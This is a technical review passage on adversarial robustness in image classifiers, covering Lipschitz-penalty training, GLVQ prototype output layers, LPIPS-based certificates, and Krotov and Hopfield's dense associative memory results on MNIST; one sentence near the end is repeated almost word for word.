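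None of these networks has a certificate, because 95 percent of the sampled CIFAR-10 pairs broke the limit. Even a network whose sampled pairs all stayed within the limit might not be safe, because the neighbours come from random noise, and Sutton and colleagues showed that random changes poorly predict the effects of aimed ones. The CIFAR-10 network scaled random perturbations by an average factor of 0.081. If it were sensitive along only one direction in pixel space, that average would correspond to a factor of about 5.6 along that direction. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is impractical even for many two-layer networks.

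A heavier penalty improves compliance but lowers accuracy. Raising its weight from 10 to 100 reduced the share of broken pairs on CIFAR-10 from 95 to 40 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 75.5 to 67.0 percent. On Imagenette, accuracy dropped from 66.5 to 30.7 percent.

The output layer seemed to matter more than the penalty. In many tests, GLVQ was more robust than a linear layer even on an ordinary network. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the gap that GLVQ training creates, but a linear support vector machine, which also seeks a large margin, benefited much less from Lipschitz training. Part of GLVQ's advantage could come from the attacks, which used a different loss function for GLVQ than for the other layers. The researchers started PGD from only one random point per image and left AutoAttack to future work.

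Another approach replaces pixel distance with a measure closer to human perception. Khan and colleagues cite a 2022 prototype classifier by Voráček and Hein that uses LPIPS, a distance computed from the features of a neural network. It classified 80.3 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and had certificates for 40.5 percent within a set LPIPS limit. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept only 9.8 percent accuracy against attacks within the same limit. The certificates do not cover a fixed change in pixels, though, because LPIPS depends on a network that may itself be sensitive to small perturbations.

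### Associative memory and the power n

In all these defences, the designer decides that the classifier should use prototypes. Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, study a network that shifts from features to prototypes as a single number, n, increases. It stores 2,000 learned patterns, each with an image part and a value for each class. To score a class, it compares two totals, one with that class's output switched on and one with it off. Each pattern contributes

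F(s) = sⁿ if s is positive, and 0 otherwise

where s measures how well the pattern matches the image and the chosen outputs.

As the power n increases, the decision depends less on many patterns together and more on the closest one. For example, if one pattern has a match of 1 and ten others have matches of 0.8, then with n = 2 the ten contribute 6.4 together and outweigh the best match, which contributes 1. With n = 30, the ten contribute only about 0.012, so the decision depends almost entirely on the best match.

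Krotov and Hopfield trained the network on MNIST with the power n set to 2, 3, 20 and 30. At low powers, the learned patterns were features useful for several digits. At high powers, most looked like a prototype of one digit, though they were not copies of training images. Test error stayed between 1.4 and 1.8 percent.

The researchers then started from random noise and changed the image until the network classified it as a chosen digit. The results looked like speckled noise with n = 2 or 3, as they did for the networks Nguyen and colleagues fooled, but like handwritten digits with n = 20 or 30. The high-power network's logit-maximising inputs were therefore much closer to prototypes in the human sense.

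A similar difference appeared at the decision boundaries. Krotov and Hopfield altered an image of a real digit, moving it towards the class the network ranked second until that class tied with the first. At low powers, the tied image looked like the original with a little noise. At n = 30, it looked like a blend of two digits or had a faint second digit behind the first.

The n = 30 network correctly classified 97 percent of the images that had just crossed the boundary of the n = 2 or n = 3 network. This shows resistance to transferred attacks, but not to an attacker who knows the network. Attacks computed on the n = 30 network itself succeeded almost every time, because the procedure had no limit on the size of the perturbation and continued until the label changed. The experiment therefore gives no robust accuracy to compare with that of adversarial training.

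*Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) still left the link between the power n and resistance to adversarial inputs for further work. It noted that Krotov and Hopfield had connected higher powers with prototypes and with resistance in separate papers.

 It pointed out that Krotov and Hopfield had connected higher powers with prototypes and with resistance in separate papers.

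*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) explains adversarial attacks with a simplified model, in which a gradient attack finds features stored in the weights and adds them to the image. If the network stores separate features, the attacker can add a few that mean nothing to a person, but if it stores whole examples, the attack has to move the image towards a meaningful example, a change that a person would also notice.

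*Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (Gaikwad, 2026) considers how such a network recovers a stored pattern while an attacker keeps flipping some of its bits. If the network stores few patterns for its size, recovery is guaranteed when the attacker flips less than a share 1/(2n) of the bits during each full round of updates. This limit falls from 25 percent for n = 2 to 1.7 percent for n = 30, so the proven tolerance does not follow the trend in the MNIST results. The bound does not contradict those results, because it is conservative and concerns memory retrieval rather than image classification. The actual tolerance may not shrink as n grows.

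*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) also warns against extending the MNIST results to other designs, because using units that raise their inputs to a high power does not by itself make a network robust.
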